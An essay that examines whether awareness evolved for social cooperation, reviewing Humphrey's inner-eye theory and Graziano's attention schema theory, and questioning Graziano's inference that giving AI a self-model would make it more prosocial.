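# Did awareness evolve for social cooperation, and would machines inherit the benefit?

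## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Most research on consciousness is about how brains produce it, and a smaller literature is about why it evolved. Several scientists and philosophers have proposed that awareness arose, or spread, because it helped animals, or humans in particular, deal with one another. Awareness here means having a subjective experience of something and being able to report it, as when a woman sees a dog in the road and can say that she sees it.

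Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist who holds one of these theories, concludes from his theory that engineers who worry about dangerous AI should try to build awareness into it. The argument from evolution to engineering has four steps.

1. Awareness is, or depends on, a self-model, meaning information that a system holds about its own states and uses to predict, control or report them.
2. Natural selection favoured that self-model because it helped its owners deal with others.
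3. The help lay in cooperation.
4. A machine with the same self-model would therefore be more prosocial.

Each step appears in Graziano's writing, though he does not number them. For step 1, Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and that the content of this model leads people to conclude that they have subjective experience. For step 2, Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, counts social cognition among the primary uses of awareness. For example, to guess whether Frank will sit in a chair, an observer must first suppose that Frank has noticed it. Step 3 is clearest in a January 2023 essay for the Wall Street Journal, where he wrote that consciousness is part of the tool kit evolution supplied "to make us an empathetic, prosocial species" (quoted in Futurism). For step 4, he wrote in 2017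 that computers without the capacity to attribute consciousness to themselves and to people "are sociopaths". More recently, in a podcast interview summarised in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he argued that theory of mind and self-modelling could make AI genuinely cooperative, whereas today's systems merely comply.

Each step can fail on its own. Someone could agree that awareness is a self-model but think it evolved to steer attention, which a solitary animal also needs to do. Someone else could accept that awareness has a social origin but question whether it evolved for cooperation, since animals also cheat and fight one another. Step 4 applies a claim about creatures with a long history of living together to a machine with no such history, so proving the other three steps would not prove it.

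### Kinds of consciousness

Writers on this subject use "consciousness" and "awareness" for several different things. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, which introduces a journal issue on the topic, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) ask authors to say which one they mean, because different phenomena probably have different functions.

Suppose a man lying in bed hears a creak on the stairs. The creak sounds a certain way to him. This felt side of experience, what it is like to hear a creak, see red or be in pain, is phenomenal consciousness. He also registers that something is on the stairs, which is awareness of the world. If he then notices that he is unsure whether he heard a footstep or old wood settling, that is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. A mental content is access conscious when reasoning, decision-making and (in humans) speech can all draw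 on it. Whether phenomenal and access consciousness ever occur separately in nature is an open question. Fitch and colleagues treat them as distinct concepts that may describe two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

The word "sentience" usually stands for phenomenal consciousness too, with the stress on its pleasant or unpleasant quality.

*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) collects separate hypotheses about why phenomenal and access consciousness evolved. Phenomenal consciousness may have evolved to monitor the surroundings quickly, or to give experiences a value so that an animal can compare them. Access consciousness may have evolved in species that combine information from several senses for communication, planning or social coordination. On this division, a social account of access consciousness could be entirely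 right even if phenomenal consciousness has no social function.

LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are*, divides consciousness differently, following the psychologist Endel Tulving. He separates a tacit sense that one's body and thoughts are one's own, explicit awareness of facts and concepts, and explicit awareness of oneself as existing over time. Tulving tied each to its own kind of memory. LeDoux suggests that the tacit sense made early mammals more flexible in foraging, escaping danger and choosing mates, and that explicit knowledge let primates predict the results of their actions. He also warns that the metacognitive processes researchers can measure come before conscious experience and may occur without producing it, so a monkey that tracks its own uncertainty does not necessarily feel uncertain.

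The social theories differ over which kind they explain. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey means the felt side. The philosopher Kristin Andrews and the psychologist Noam Miller mean sentience, particularly the bad feeling of being separated from a group and the good feeling of rejoining it. Graziano's theory explains how a brain or a machine comes to claim a subjective experience and cannot tell the difference between claiming one and having one. He states outright that it does not explain how people have one. Readers who think the painfulness of pain is a further fact, beyond anything the sufferer believes or reports, will see his version of step 1 as a theory of something else. Graziano thinks there is no further fact to explain, which is also why he thinks engineers could build consciousness with current technology.

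### What it means for awareness to have a function

Step 2 is a claim about function, a word biologists use in two senses. The selected function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection spread or kept it. The causal-role function is what the trait does now in the system that contains it, whatever its history. Fitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with feathers. Fossils of feathered dinosaurs show that feathers came before powered flight, so feathers cannot have first spread because they helped animals fly. Selection for flying did later shape the flight feathers of living birds, which are light, springy and asymmetrical, with a curve that helps generate lift. Ostriches descend from birds that flew and have kept their wing feathers, which may now help with temperature control or display, so inferring the feathers' history from their present use would give the wrong answer.

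An exaptation is an existing trait put to a new use. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* covers their work in a review of constraints on adaptation. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, gives the example of feathers, which selection may have favoured for warmth before they were used for flight. A by-product is a trait that spread because it came with another trait, not because of any effect of its own. The usual example is the sound of the heartbeat, which spread because hearts pump blood.

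On Graziano's account, the social use of awareness looks like an exaptation, at least at first. In the 2017 paper he proposes that the model of attention first evolved to control attention, perhaps more than half a billion years ago, and that people also apply it to one another. Social life would then be to awareness roughly what flight is to feathers. Step 2 could still be true, because selection went on to reshape feathers for flight and may have reshaped the self-model for social life. But the evidence to look for would then be features of the model that help in reading other animals and make little difference to controlling one's own attention.

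The possibility that consciousness is a by-product is a bigger problem for theories of phenomenal consciousness. Many accounts attribute the survival benefit to valence, the goodness or badness of a state. Mikhalevich points out that if valence and felt experience are separate traits, selection may have acted on valence alone and the feeling may have come with it. Whether they are separate depends on how biologists should divide a mind into traits, which nobody has settled. She also sees little reason to presume that consciousness is an adaptation. Biologists reasonably suspect that a trait is an adaptation when it is complex and burdensome to the organism, but there is as yet no independent evidence that consciousness is either.

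Fitch and colleagues are more confident that feeling itself affects behavior. They argue that natural selection acts only on outward effects, so if feeling evolved for something, a creature without it would have to behave differently in some situation. Philosophers who disagree appeal to the "zombie", an imaginary being that acts exactly like a person and feels nothing. But if the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where an injury happened, for example, then a creature that merely flinched and cried out would go back there, and a perfect zombie is impossible. Fitch and colleagues admit that this may beg the question, because the zombie's defenders stipulate that the learning happens anyway. They are betting that scientific evidence will support their view, and the social theories of phenomenal consciousness depend on the same bet.

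A mixed history is also possible. Léa Moncoucy and her colleagues, in *The value of consciousness* (2025), suggest that experience began as a rough signal of how good or bad a state was for survival, and that animals with flexible enough behaviour then started to pursue the feelings for their own sake, sometimes at the expense of survival. If they are right, a trait's original benefit is a poor guide to its later effects.

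For step 4, a self-model's causal role matters more than its history, because a designer who copies one copies at most what it does, and may fail to copy even that. Fitch and colleagues remark that feathers alone are not enough for flight, which also takes a wing and a body suited to it. A self-model may likewise support cooperation only in an animal that also has certain feelings or depends on partners for food.

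### Coordination, cooperation and prosocial motive

Steps 3 and 4 use terms that people often confuse in everyday speech. Coordination is fitting one's actions to another's, whatever the motive. Cooperation is acting together for mutual benefit, or acting for another's benefit at some loss to oneself. A prosocial motive is caring about another's good for its own sake.

A phone scam shows how mindreading, coordination, cooperation and prosocial motivation differ. A con man calls a widow, claims to be from her bank's fraud department, and tells her that thieves are emptying her account. He waits while she looks for her card, and when she hesitates he slows down and offers to let her speak to a police officer, who is really his accomplice. He is a good mindreader, because he attributes beliefs, desires and feelings to the widow to predict what she will do, and has guessed what will frighten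 her. He also coordinates smoothly with her throughout the call. He cooperates with his accomplice, since they work together and split the money, though neither need care what happens to the other. He has no prosocial motive towards the widow. Her neighbour has one but is a poor mindreader, and brings her lilies without knowing that they make her ill.

So if "prosocial" means caring, evidence that a self-model improves prediction, or even teamwork, is not yet evidence for step 4. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) reports the nearest experiments, which trained small image-classifying networks with and without a component that predicted the network's own attention. The networks with it were better at telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, and their own patterns were easier for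 others to judge. Pairs of them also did better at a task in which each had to predict the other in order to paint a scene together. Farrell and colleagues suggest that these gains would make an agent a more effective member of a cooperative group. That may be so, but they are gains in skill and coordination, which would also help the trickster.

Graziano has a partial answer. He writes that human sociopaths are evidently conscious, can attribute consciousness to themselves, and may also know as a matter of fact that other people have minds. But they appear to lack an automatic perception of consciousness in others, which he calls the root of empathy, so other people are like mechanical objects to them. On this view, the trickster has only the intellectual knowledge. The reply depends on a further claim, that anyone who automatically perceives awareness in others will come to care about them.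 But a cruel person could perhaps have this perception too, and cruelty seems to require it.

### Who holds which view

The social theorists agree on little beyond the broad idea. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, thinks that creatures with felt experience could model in themselves what their companions were feeling, and so came to read other minds. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, go much further back, to the Cambrian period, when animals first became flexible in their behaviour and so harder for their companions to predict. They argue that the original adaptive function of consciousness was coordinating with the group. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares apes with children, emphasises shared intentionality, the forming of joint goals and joint attention with a partner as a "we". Another line of work, which the neuroscientist Chris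 Frith has helped to develop, starts from metacognition and the advantage of telling a partner how sure one is. The biologist Robert Trivers linked self-knowledge to deception, proposing that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

Other theories of why consciousness evolved don't depend on social life. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect the simplest phenomenal consciousness with an open-ended capacity for learning by association. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch propose that valence gives an animal a common scale for weighing competing needs, as when a hermit crab decides whether to leave its shell for another. These accounts need not exclude the social ones, and Fitch and colleagues expect many of the proposed functions to turn out correct for different facets of consciousness. But the accounts do conflict with any claim that dealing with others was the first function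 of consciousness.

That conflict bears on step 2, and solitary animals are the obvious test of that step, since a conscious animal that lives alone would need some other reason to be conscious. It also matters whether a theorist means social life in a species' past or in an individual's upbringing. Axel Cleeremans and his colleagues hold that phenomenal awareness requires a rich social environment from which a creature can build models of itself. *Consciousness in Solitude* objects that only social animals with sophisticated brains could then be conscious, which fits badly with evolutionary thinking.

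The dispute over step 3 is about whether selection rewarded animals for helping one another or for outwitting one another, and whether humans inherit mindreading at all or learn it from the adults around them. All sides rely on reconstructions of the distant past. In *How to Live in the Moment*, de Weerd and Dung (2025) doubt that such reconstructions can confirm a theory of consciousness, but grant that they can suggest one. Step 4 raises two questions that fossils could not settle. The first is whether a self-model would do in a machine what it did in an animal. The second is whether it made the animal care about others or only made it good at dealing with them.

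## Humphrey's view that consciousness serves to read other minds

Nicholas Humphrey's first paper on the subject, *The social function of intellect* (1976), was about intelligence rather than consciousness. It began with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors round America's scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left in them, so Ford ordered his factory to make worse ones. Humphrey thought natural selection was at least as economical and didn't maintain abilities that an animal has no use for. If apes seem cleverer than their lives require, then biologists have probably underestimated how much intelligence those lives demand.

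Apes seem cleverer than they need to be. In laboratories they solve problems by putting facts together in new ways, but Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee doing this to solve a practical problem. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying. The anthropologist Geza Teleki found that he couldn't work out in advance which stick to use, and had to learn by imitating an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. The gorillas Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play.

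He found his answer while watching a colleague's monkeys in Cambridge. They lived in groups of eight or nine in bare cages, and he worried that this would dull them. Then he noticed an infant pestering its mother, and a female sidling up to a male who was grooming another female, and saw that the monkeys had each other to explore. Companions are harder to deal with than termites because they react. As in chess, each move changes what the other player will do, so a social animal has to plan several moves ahead while its own behaviour keeps changing the evidence it relies on.

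Humphrey's 1976 paper describes group life as both cooperative and competitive. It lets the young spend a long childhood learning from their elders, which requires everyone to tolerate dependants and share with them. But food and mates are scarce, so members also gain by exploiting one another. Humphrey proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together", but in his account competition drives intelligence upwards. Animals that outwit their companions have more offspring, so each generation is harder to outwit than the last. Other researchers later developed this half of the argument under the name Machiavellian intelligence. Humphrey also wrote that sympathy, a tendency to make a partner's goals partly one's own, limits the selfishness of social animals. He thought sympathy was probably an adaptation too, but his argument from surplus cleverness does not explain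 it.

The surplus of intelligence is open to doubt. Humphrey admitted that someone watching Einstein through field glasses might have concluded that he had a humdrum mind, and replied that Einstein showed his genius only on rare occasions, in artificial situations. But an ability can be worth having even if it is rarely needed. If a gorilla has to reason its way to food once in ten years, during a drought, someone watching for two months would probably miss it.

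Humphrey said his thesis would fail if species with more complex societies were not also more intelligent. He named two awkward cases, wolves, which have complex societies but perhaps not the intelligence to match, and orang-utans, which are intelligent but perhaps lack complex societies. Neither social complexity nor intelligence had an agreed measure, and later researchers have mostly compared brain sizes instead. Humphrey wanted a laboratory test of social skill in which an animal would have to get what it wanted from a partner, possibly a robot, that kept changing in response to the animal.

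### The inner eye

Six years later, Humphrey (1982) brought consciousness into the argument in *Consciousness*, a magazine article subtitled "a just-so story". He pointed out that biologists held two incompatible beliefs, that consciousness is wholly private and that it evolved because it was useful. He concluded, as Fitch and colleagues did decades later, that if consciousness evolved, it must show in behaviour. By consciousness he meant a person's awareness of their own feelings, wishes and moods. He noted that some would call this self-consciousness, but said he knew of no other kind.

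Humphrey proposed that consciousness works as an inner eye, which lets a person see some of the brain mechanism that controls his behaviour and that nobody else can see. A man who finds himself looking in the larder, for example, knows that he is hungry. Over the years he learns which feelings come with which circumstances, and what they make him do. When he sees someone else in the same circumstances, he supposes that person has the same feeling and will act as he would. Humphrey compared him to someone whose own fire sends smoke up the chimney, and who can hardly help imagining a fire in the house across the road when he sees smoke coming out of it.

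Suppose Tom and Daniel are sitting by a campfire, and Daniel's wife is laughing with a newcomer. Daniel has gone quiet. Tom has never seen him in this position, but he was once jealous himself, and he remembers straining to hear what was said, lying awake, and shouting at his brother the next morning over a borrowed knife. So Tom expects Daniel to pick a quarrel over something trivial tomorrow.

Humphrey contrasts Tom with a behaviourist, who predicts people only from what he has seen them do. Humphrey thought our ancestors predicted each other this way for millions of years, and that most social animals, perhaps all except humans, still do. A behaviourist could learn about jealousy only by watching several jealous husbands and working out that details like laughter mattered and details like the weather didn't, while Tom only needs to have been jealous once himself. Humphrey suggested that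 this advantage became decisive when our ancestors took up hunting and gathering on the African savanna, at least three or four million years ago, because they then depended on sharing and trust, which also gave them new opportunities to cheat.

Tom can use his prediction to calm Daniel down, or to goad him into making a fool of himself. Humphrey's story allows for both. When he imagines the first conscious humans competing with unconscious ones, he names them Portia and Iago, and Iago ruins Othello by exploiting his jealousy. The inner eye would therefore have been useful to both cooperative and treacherous people, and something else, perhaps the sympathy of the 1976 paper, would have to determine which use prevailed.

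### What the inner eye needs

The method works only if people see their own minds fairly accurately and other people's minds resemble theirs. Humphrey claims only a limited correspondence between conscious feelings and the workings of the brain, so Tom doesn't need to know anything about neurons. But he does have to know why he shouted at his brother. If he wrongly believes it was about the knife, he will expect Daniel to stay calm as long as nobody borrows anything.

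Some philosophers think such mistakes are normal. Peter Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), a piece for the National Humanities Center, holds that people use a single mindreading faculty on both themselves and others. On his view, it never observes a belief or an intention directly and can only interpret sensory material, such as images and inner speech, much as it interprets another person's face. In *Whose access?*, Daniel Dennett speculates that the language people use to describe their minds to one another has been getting simpler, as English does when people from many countries work in it together, so what people can say about their minds may be simpler than what goes on in them.

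Carruthers's theory would damage only part of Humphrey's argument, because it concerns beliefs, desires and intentions and leaves people with access to their sensations. Tom could still notice a pang and a tight throat, though he would have to infer that he wanted revenge. The theory is a larger threat to Humphrey's order of events, since people might have evolved the ability to interpret others first and later applied it to themselves.

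Humphrey took the second condition, that others resemble oneself, from Thomas Hobbes, who assumed a "similitude" between one man's thoughts and passions and another's. The assumption is safest for hunger, fear and pain, and less safe for grief. A man who would want company if his wife died may bring his widowed friend soup every evening, while the widower, who copes by working late, dreads the visits. The visitor can only learn how his friend differs from him by watching him, which is the behaviourist's method, so good mindreaders probably need both introspection and observation.

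Humphrey had already described people using the method on things that don't resemble them at all. In his 1976 paper, he suggested that gamblers keep betting on red after a run of losses because they expect the roulette wheel to give in to persistence, as a person might.

### From reading minds to having a self

Humphrey developed his idea of the inner eye in two books, *Consciousness Regained* (1983) and *The Inner Eye* (1986), and later shifted his emphasis. In his 2007 paper *The society of selves*, he summed up the view that he and others had reached, which was that humans have a special talent for reading minds, that this talent rests on sharing feelings and goals, and that "humans alone care" what it is like to be in someone else's place. He said that he had not changed his mind but wanted to "pull back a bit", because he thought too much stress on sharing could miss the crucial point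 that each conscious self is also separate from every other.

By the time of his book *Sentience* (2022) and the 2025 paper, the separate self had become the centre of the theory, which now explained phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, rather than awareness of one's own motives. *Phenomenal consciousness* suggests how it could have evolved. An amoeba-like animal wriggles one way when light falls on it and another way when it touches salt. Its descendants keep a copy of the command for each wriggle and read the copy to learn what is happening to them. Later the wriggling stops being useful, and the command goes to the brain's map of the body instead. The command and the map now feed each other in a loop, which can settle into a stable pattern that the animal experiences as the redness of red or the saltiness of salt. Humphrey calls the story "something of a try-on" and expects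 it to be at best partly right.

He argues that such experiences benefit an animal by giving it a self that matters to it. The animal then realises that its companions probably have selves too, comes to respect their worth, and finds that it can model their feelings in itself. Mindreading now comes last in the sequence, and respect for others, which in 1976 needed a separate trait, follows from consciousness itself. Humphrey offers no argument for that step beyond its plausibility. He is less optimistic in Boag's *Nicholas Humphrey*, a magazine interview, where he says that people enter other minds to manipulate and exploit them as well as to encourage and help them. He also says there that the demands of social life drove the evolution of sentience.

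In 1982 Humphrey doubted that any animal except humans was conscious. He now limits consciousness to mammals and birds, and dates sentience to about 200 million years ago. Warm blood made these animals independent of the weather and, by his estimate, nearly tripled the speed of their nerve cells, which would have made the loops easier to sustain. He looks for three signs of sentience: a robust sense of self, pleasure in sensation for its own sake, and the use of one's own mind to understand another's feelings. He finds them in dogs and parrots but not in lizards or octopuses. He thinks that if engineers gave an octopus phenomenal consciousness, it would affect the animal's survival so little that the new genes would soon disappear.

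Other researchers interpret the animal evidence more generously. *Illuminating consciousness* cites reports of mirror self-recognition in fish, which looks like a sense of self, as well as cognitive biases in honeybees and delayed gratification in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) find growing evidence that birds have sensory awareness and self-awareness, though not enough for a strong conclusion. They argue that bird brains fit two theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, which says that a mental content becomes conscious when it is available to the whole system. This helps Humphrey less than it appears to, because he accepts global workspace theory only as an account of what he calls cognitive consciousness, which he also grants to bees and frogs.

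### What blindsight shows

Humphrey's main evidence that seeing can occur without feeling is blindsight, the ability to use visual information without any visual sensation. As a student he worked with a monkey called Helen, whose visual cortex his supervisor, Larry Weiskrantz, had removed. She seemed completely blind. Humphrey played with her and offered her treats, and within a week she was reaching for a flashing light. Seven years later she could run round an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, though when something frightened her she stumbled about as if in the dark.

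Weiskrantz then tested DB, a man who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said that he saw nothing on one side. When Weiskrantz made him guess, DB got the position and shape of objects right, and was astonished. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, other patients can also locate flashes of light accurately in the blind area, yet classify the same flashes as blanks when allowed to.

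Humphrey emphasises that DB did not feel that the guesses were his own, and argues that someone who lost all sensation would lose their whole self in the same way. A more recent patient, TN, makes this harder to believe. He lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes and reports no visual sensation anywhere. Yet he can walk through a room full of obstacles, recognise colours and facial expressions, and comment unprompted on what he perceives. Humphrey, who has examined him, suggests that patients like DB disown their blindsight because the normal sight on their other side overshadows it. If so, DB's case is poor evidence that a creature without sensations would have no self. TN's case doesn't settle the matter either, since he still has all his non-visual sensations, including pain.

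### Could an unfeeling brain do the same?

The most obvious objection to the inner eye is that it could work without anyone feeling anything. Tom's brain could run Daniel's situation through the machinery that normally produces Tom's own behaviour, block the result before it reached his muscles, and predict that Daniel will pick a quarrel. This would use Tom as a model of Daniel and have all the advantages over the behaviourist, without Tom feeling any jealousy. The 1982 story leaves out this possibility, since its unconscious players can only watch from outside. The philosopher Jerry Fodor generalised the objection, writing that, as far as anybody knows, our minds could do everything they do just as well without being conscious.

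Humphrey answers that such a surprising faculty is unlikely to be a by-product, so biologists should look for its effects. That may be a good reason to look, but as Fitch and colleagues say of the zombie argument, a function would show that creatures without feeling must behave differently only if nothing else performs it. Unconscious simulation is a reason to doubt that mindreading meets this condition.

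Humphrey's more specific answer is that without phenomenal consciousness people would lose themselves. An unfeeling simulator might predict Daniel perfectly, but neither its own life nor Daniel's would matter to it. That is what people value in being conscious, but it may not be what selection favoured. Humphrey has also given up much of the 1982 argument. He now thinks that frogs and octopuses have access to their own mental states without feeling anything, and he told Boag that AI systems may have such access too, though he sees no reason to think that existing language models feel pain. That access was the whole advantage of the inner eye. If an animal can have it without feeling, the special contribution of feeling would have to be that it makes the animal care about what it finds, in itself or in a companion. Humphrey would then need separate evidence that caring helped our ancestors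 to survive.

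## Graziano's view that awareness is a model of attention

Whereas Humphrey asks what good it does an animal to feel, Michael Graziano asks why people say that they feel, because an observer can record such claims and a brain must somehow produce them. In *Rethinking Consciousness*, an interview with Nesterak, he complained that most theories don't explain this. Someone who thinks consciousness is a vibration in the firing of neurons, for example, still has to explain how the vibration would lead anyone to talk about having an inner life. Graziano means his own explanation, attention schema theory, to cover awareness of anything, whether a colour, a memory or a toothache, and treats self-awareness as one case among many.

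### From competing signals to a claim of awareness

Graziano defines attention as a brain process, which a person need not feel or know about. Suppose a woman is looking at a pile of change, an example from *A Mechanistic Theory of Consciousness* (Graziano and Webb, 2014). Signals for the coins compete in her visual system, and as one gains strength, it suppresses the others. The signal for a dime may win because light glints off the coin, or because she needs a dime for a parking meter. It then has more influence than the other signals on what she remembers and does next.

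Her brain also has to control this competition, and engineers have found that a complicated system is easier to control with a model of it. The brain has such a model of the body, called the body schema, which tracks the size, position and movement of the limbs. If a man's arm is numb and he can't see it, the model lacks the information it needs, so he overshoots when he reaches for a cup and has trouble holding the arm still. Graziano proposes that the brain has a similar model of attention, the attention schema, which represents what attention is on, how it tends to shift and how it will affect memory and behaviour.

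Both models are crude. The body schema contains nothing about muscle proteins or where muscles attach to bone, because nobody needs these details to pick up a cup. Graziano and Webb imagine an alien scientist who can read a person's body schema but cannot dissect a body, and so concludes that human limbs move by magic. The attention schema likewise contains nothing about neurons or competing signals. It links a description of the dime to a description of the woman. It represents the relation between them as a kind of mental grasp, located vaguely inside her, that lets her act on the dime and remember it.

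If someone asks the woman about the dime, she can say that it is small and silver. If they ask what her grasp of it is made of, she has no information to answer with, because the model gives that grasp no physical properties. So she says that it isn't physical, and that it is her experience of the dime. Telling her that she is only reporting what is in a model won't help, because nothing in the model identifies it as a model. Graziano compares this to the colour white. Before Newton, scholars thought white light was pure brightness with no colour in it, and people who know this is wrong still see it that way.

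Graziano and Webb (2014) call awareness a caricature rather than an illusion, because it depicts attention, which is real. In *From Sponge to Human* (2017), they more bluntly call subjective awareness physically incoherent. The two descriptions are compatible because brains really do attend to things but, on this theory, contain no ethereal inner grasp.

In 2014, Graziano and Webb drew a prediction from the comparison with the body schema. People sometimes attend to things without being aware of them. If awareness is the model that helps to control attention, their attention should then behave like the numb arm. Graziano and Webb's 2017 chapter describes a test. A dot appeared briefly on the left or right of a screen, and participants then had to identify a target on one side or the other. They usually responded faster when the target was on the dot's side, and the size of this advantage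 measured how much attention the dot had drawn. Rings also appeared on both sides. Participants didn't see the dot when the rings followed it by 50 milliseconds, but they did when the delay was 100 milliseconds.

Attention to a visible dot faded gradually over about 600 milliseconds, while attention to an invisible dot rose and then fell. Attention to the invisible dot was stronger at 270 milliseconds but weaker by 590. Graziano and Webb conclude that attention is less stable without awareness, as the theory predicts. But the rings came sooner on trials with invisible dots, so their timing may explain some of the difference. The experiment is also relevant only to step 1 of the argument, that awareness is a self-model, because participants were controlling their own attention and had nobody else to predict.

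### The evolutionary sequence

The 2017 chapter places the parts of the theory in evolutionary order. Sponges have no nervous system. Hydras, small relatives of jellyfish, have a simple net of nerves that responds as a whole to a touch anywhere, so it seems to select little or nothing. Their ancestors split from those of other animals 600 to 700 million years ago. A crab's eye strengthens the signals for edges, a simple form of attention in which signals compete. The ancestors of crabs and vertebrates may have separated as early as 650 million years ago, so this competition may be even older.

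Central control of attention came later. Biologists have found an optic tectum in every vertebrate they have checked, from lampreys to mammals. This part of the brain turns the eyes, head and body towards whatever stands out, and Graziano and Webb date it to about 520 million years ago. In mammals, the cortex added more flexible control, which lets an animal attend to a memory or to something it isn't looking at. Graziano and Webb think this began at least 300 million years ago. Birds and reptiles have a related structure, the wulst, but nobody knows what part it plays in controlling attention.

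Graziano and Webb think each way of controlling attention needs its own model. A frog's model would mostly describe movements of its eyes and head. They regard it as a forerunner of consciousness that most people wouldn't recognise as consciousness. A model of cortical attention would also have to cover attention to thoughts and memories. They speculate that mammals, birds and reptiles have such a model, and so have at least a simple form of conscious experience.

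Finally, animals began to use the model on one another. A zebra may not know what a lion believes, but she benefits from knowing whether it has noticed her foal. Graziano and Webb cite evidence that dogs can tell what other dogs are aware of, and some reports that apes and crows understand other minds. If all of them inherited the ability from a common ancestor, it is at least 350 million years old. Birds and mammals may instead have evolved it separately, as the 2014 paper acknowledges.

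These dates do not show that awareness controlled attention before it had a social use. Living species would have inherited both the cortical kind of control and the ability to attribute awareness from the common ancestor of birds and mammals, so comparing those species can't show which came first. Only the optic tectum is clearly older, and Graziano and Webb think that its model falls short of consciousness. They put control first mainly because of the engineering argument that a controller needs a model.

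### The 2011 version

Graziano's first full statement of the theory was more social. Graziano and Kastner (2011), in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, proposed that awareness is a product of the machinery people use to perceive one another. In their example, Abel watches Bill attend to a coffee cup. Abel needs to predict what Bill will do, so his brain represents something simple and useful, an awareness that comes from Bill and is directed at the cup. If Abel and Bill are the same man, the same machinery represents his own awareness of the cup, and when he consults that representation he says that he is aware of the cup.

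This reverses the order in Humphrey's account, where Tom knows jealousy from his own experience and uses it to understand Daniel. Graziano and Kastner object that accounts of this sort assume awareness without explaining what it is or why it evolved. They also point out that simulating someone's state of mind requires some prior idea of which state to simulate. Tom, for example, first has to notice that Daniel has heard his wife laughing. In their own proposal, specialised social areas of the brain make the first guess and simulation refines it.

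In 2011, Graziano and Kastner presumed that the abilities to perceive awareness in oneself and in others evolved together, and said that both help to predict human behaviour. Replying to critics in the same issue, they added that any animal with a perceptual model of its own attention is aware, which already made awareness less dependent on social life. By 2014, the theory held that control of one's own attention came first, and that the schema later took on other uses, such as linking information from different senses and understanding other animals. Graziano told Nesterak that one starting point for the theory was noticing how people attribute awareness to each other, so the social part came early in his thinking even though it now comes late in his account of evolution.

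Some of the 2011 commentaries suggest reasons to prefer the later order. Michiel van Elk and Olaf Blanke pointed out that infants have some awareness of their own bodies within a few months of birth, whereas reasoning about other minds emerges gradually from the fourth year. Graziano and Kastner had a partial defence, because they tied awareness only to tracking attention, which is easier than working out what someone believes. Christof Koch objected that a person can be vividly conscious of a smell or a pain in the gut, which an observer has no need to locate. Graziano and Kastner replied that people can attend to smells and pains, so a model of attention has to cover them. But a brain would need such a broad model to manage its own attention whether or not anyone was watching, so the reply fits the later version at least as well.

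The change weakens step 2, which says that natural selection favoured the self-model because it helped animals deal with others. In the 2011 version, step 2 almost followed from step 1, because the self-model came from machinery whose main job was to understand other people. In the later version, selection could have produced the whole schema in an animal that met others of its kind only to mate. The social use would then be an exaptation, as flight was for feathers, and step 2 needs separate evidence that selection reshaped the schema for that use. The change strengthens step 1, because the brain now has a reason to model its own attention that doesn't depend on social life.

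Step 3, the claim that the benefit lay in cooperation, has little support in either version. Graziano and Webb say that attributing awareness to others helps predict what they will do and makes complex cooperation possible. In their example of a zebra and a lion, the zebra gains only the ability to predict. The lion could use the same ability to tell whether the zebra has seen it coming.

### How people model each other's attention

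The strongest evidence that people use the same machinery to attribute awareness to themselves and to others comes from the temporoparietal junction, a brain area slightly above and behind the ear. Some experiments link it to reasoning about other minds, and others to attention. Damage there, particularly on the right side, can also cause hemispatial neglect, in which patients stop noticing anything on one side of space, usually the left. Graziano and Kastner thought neglect was arguably the best evidence for their theory.

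The philosophers Peter Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto broadly agreed with the theory but disagreed about what it predicted. They thought patients who lost only the model of awareness should still be able to say quickly that a line was there, and should lack only the sense of experiencing it. They thought the actual damage had more likely reached nearby systems that control attention. Graziano and Kastner replied that awareness and attention strengthen one another, so a person who lost one would be badly impaired in the other. The later experiment with dots makes this reply look too strong, since participants who couldn't see the dot still attended to it, though unsteadily. However, someone who fails to see one faint dot may still have an intact attention schema, while a patient's may be damaged.

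The 2014 paper describes a more direct test by Graziano, Webb, Kelly and other colleagues. Participants lay in a brain scanner, looked at a cartoon face beside an object, and rated how aware of the object the character seemed to be. This activated a spot in the temporoparietal junction. Later, the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a patch about a centimetre wide at that spot while the same participants tried to report dots flashing on a screen. Disrupting the spot on one side of the brain made them worse at reporting dots on the opposite side of space. Disrupting another part of the junction, two centimetres away, had no such effect.

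The control site shows that the effect wasn't simply due to a pulse somewhere in the area, but not what the spot does. Seeing a face look at something tends to shift the viewer's own attention, so the first task may have found a patch that directs attention. Disrupting such a patch would make people miss dots whether or not it helps model awareness.

A later brain-scanning study from the same research programme, *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, had participants read stories in which either they or someone else paid attention to something. The researchers could tell from patterns of activity in the left temporoparietal junction whether the character had chosen what to attend to or something had grabbed their attention. This suggests that the brain represents how attention works as well as where it is directed. Patterns in the same area also differed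 between stories about oneself and stories about others, so the brain does not treat the two cases identically, even if they share machinery. But the participants were reading, and understanding a sentence about attention may take different processes from perceiving attention in a face.

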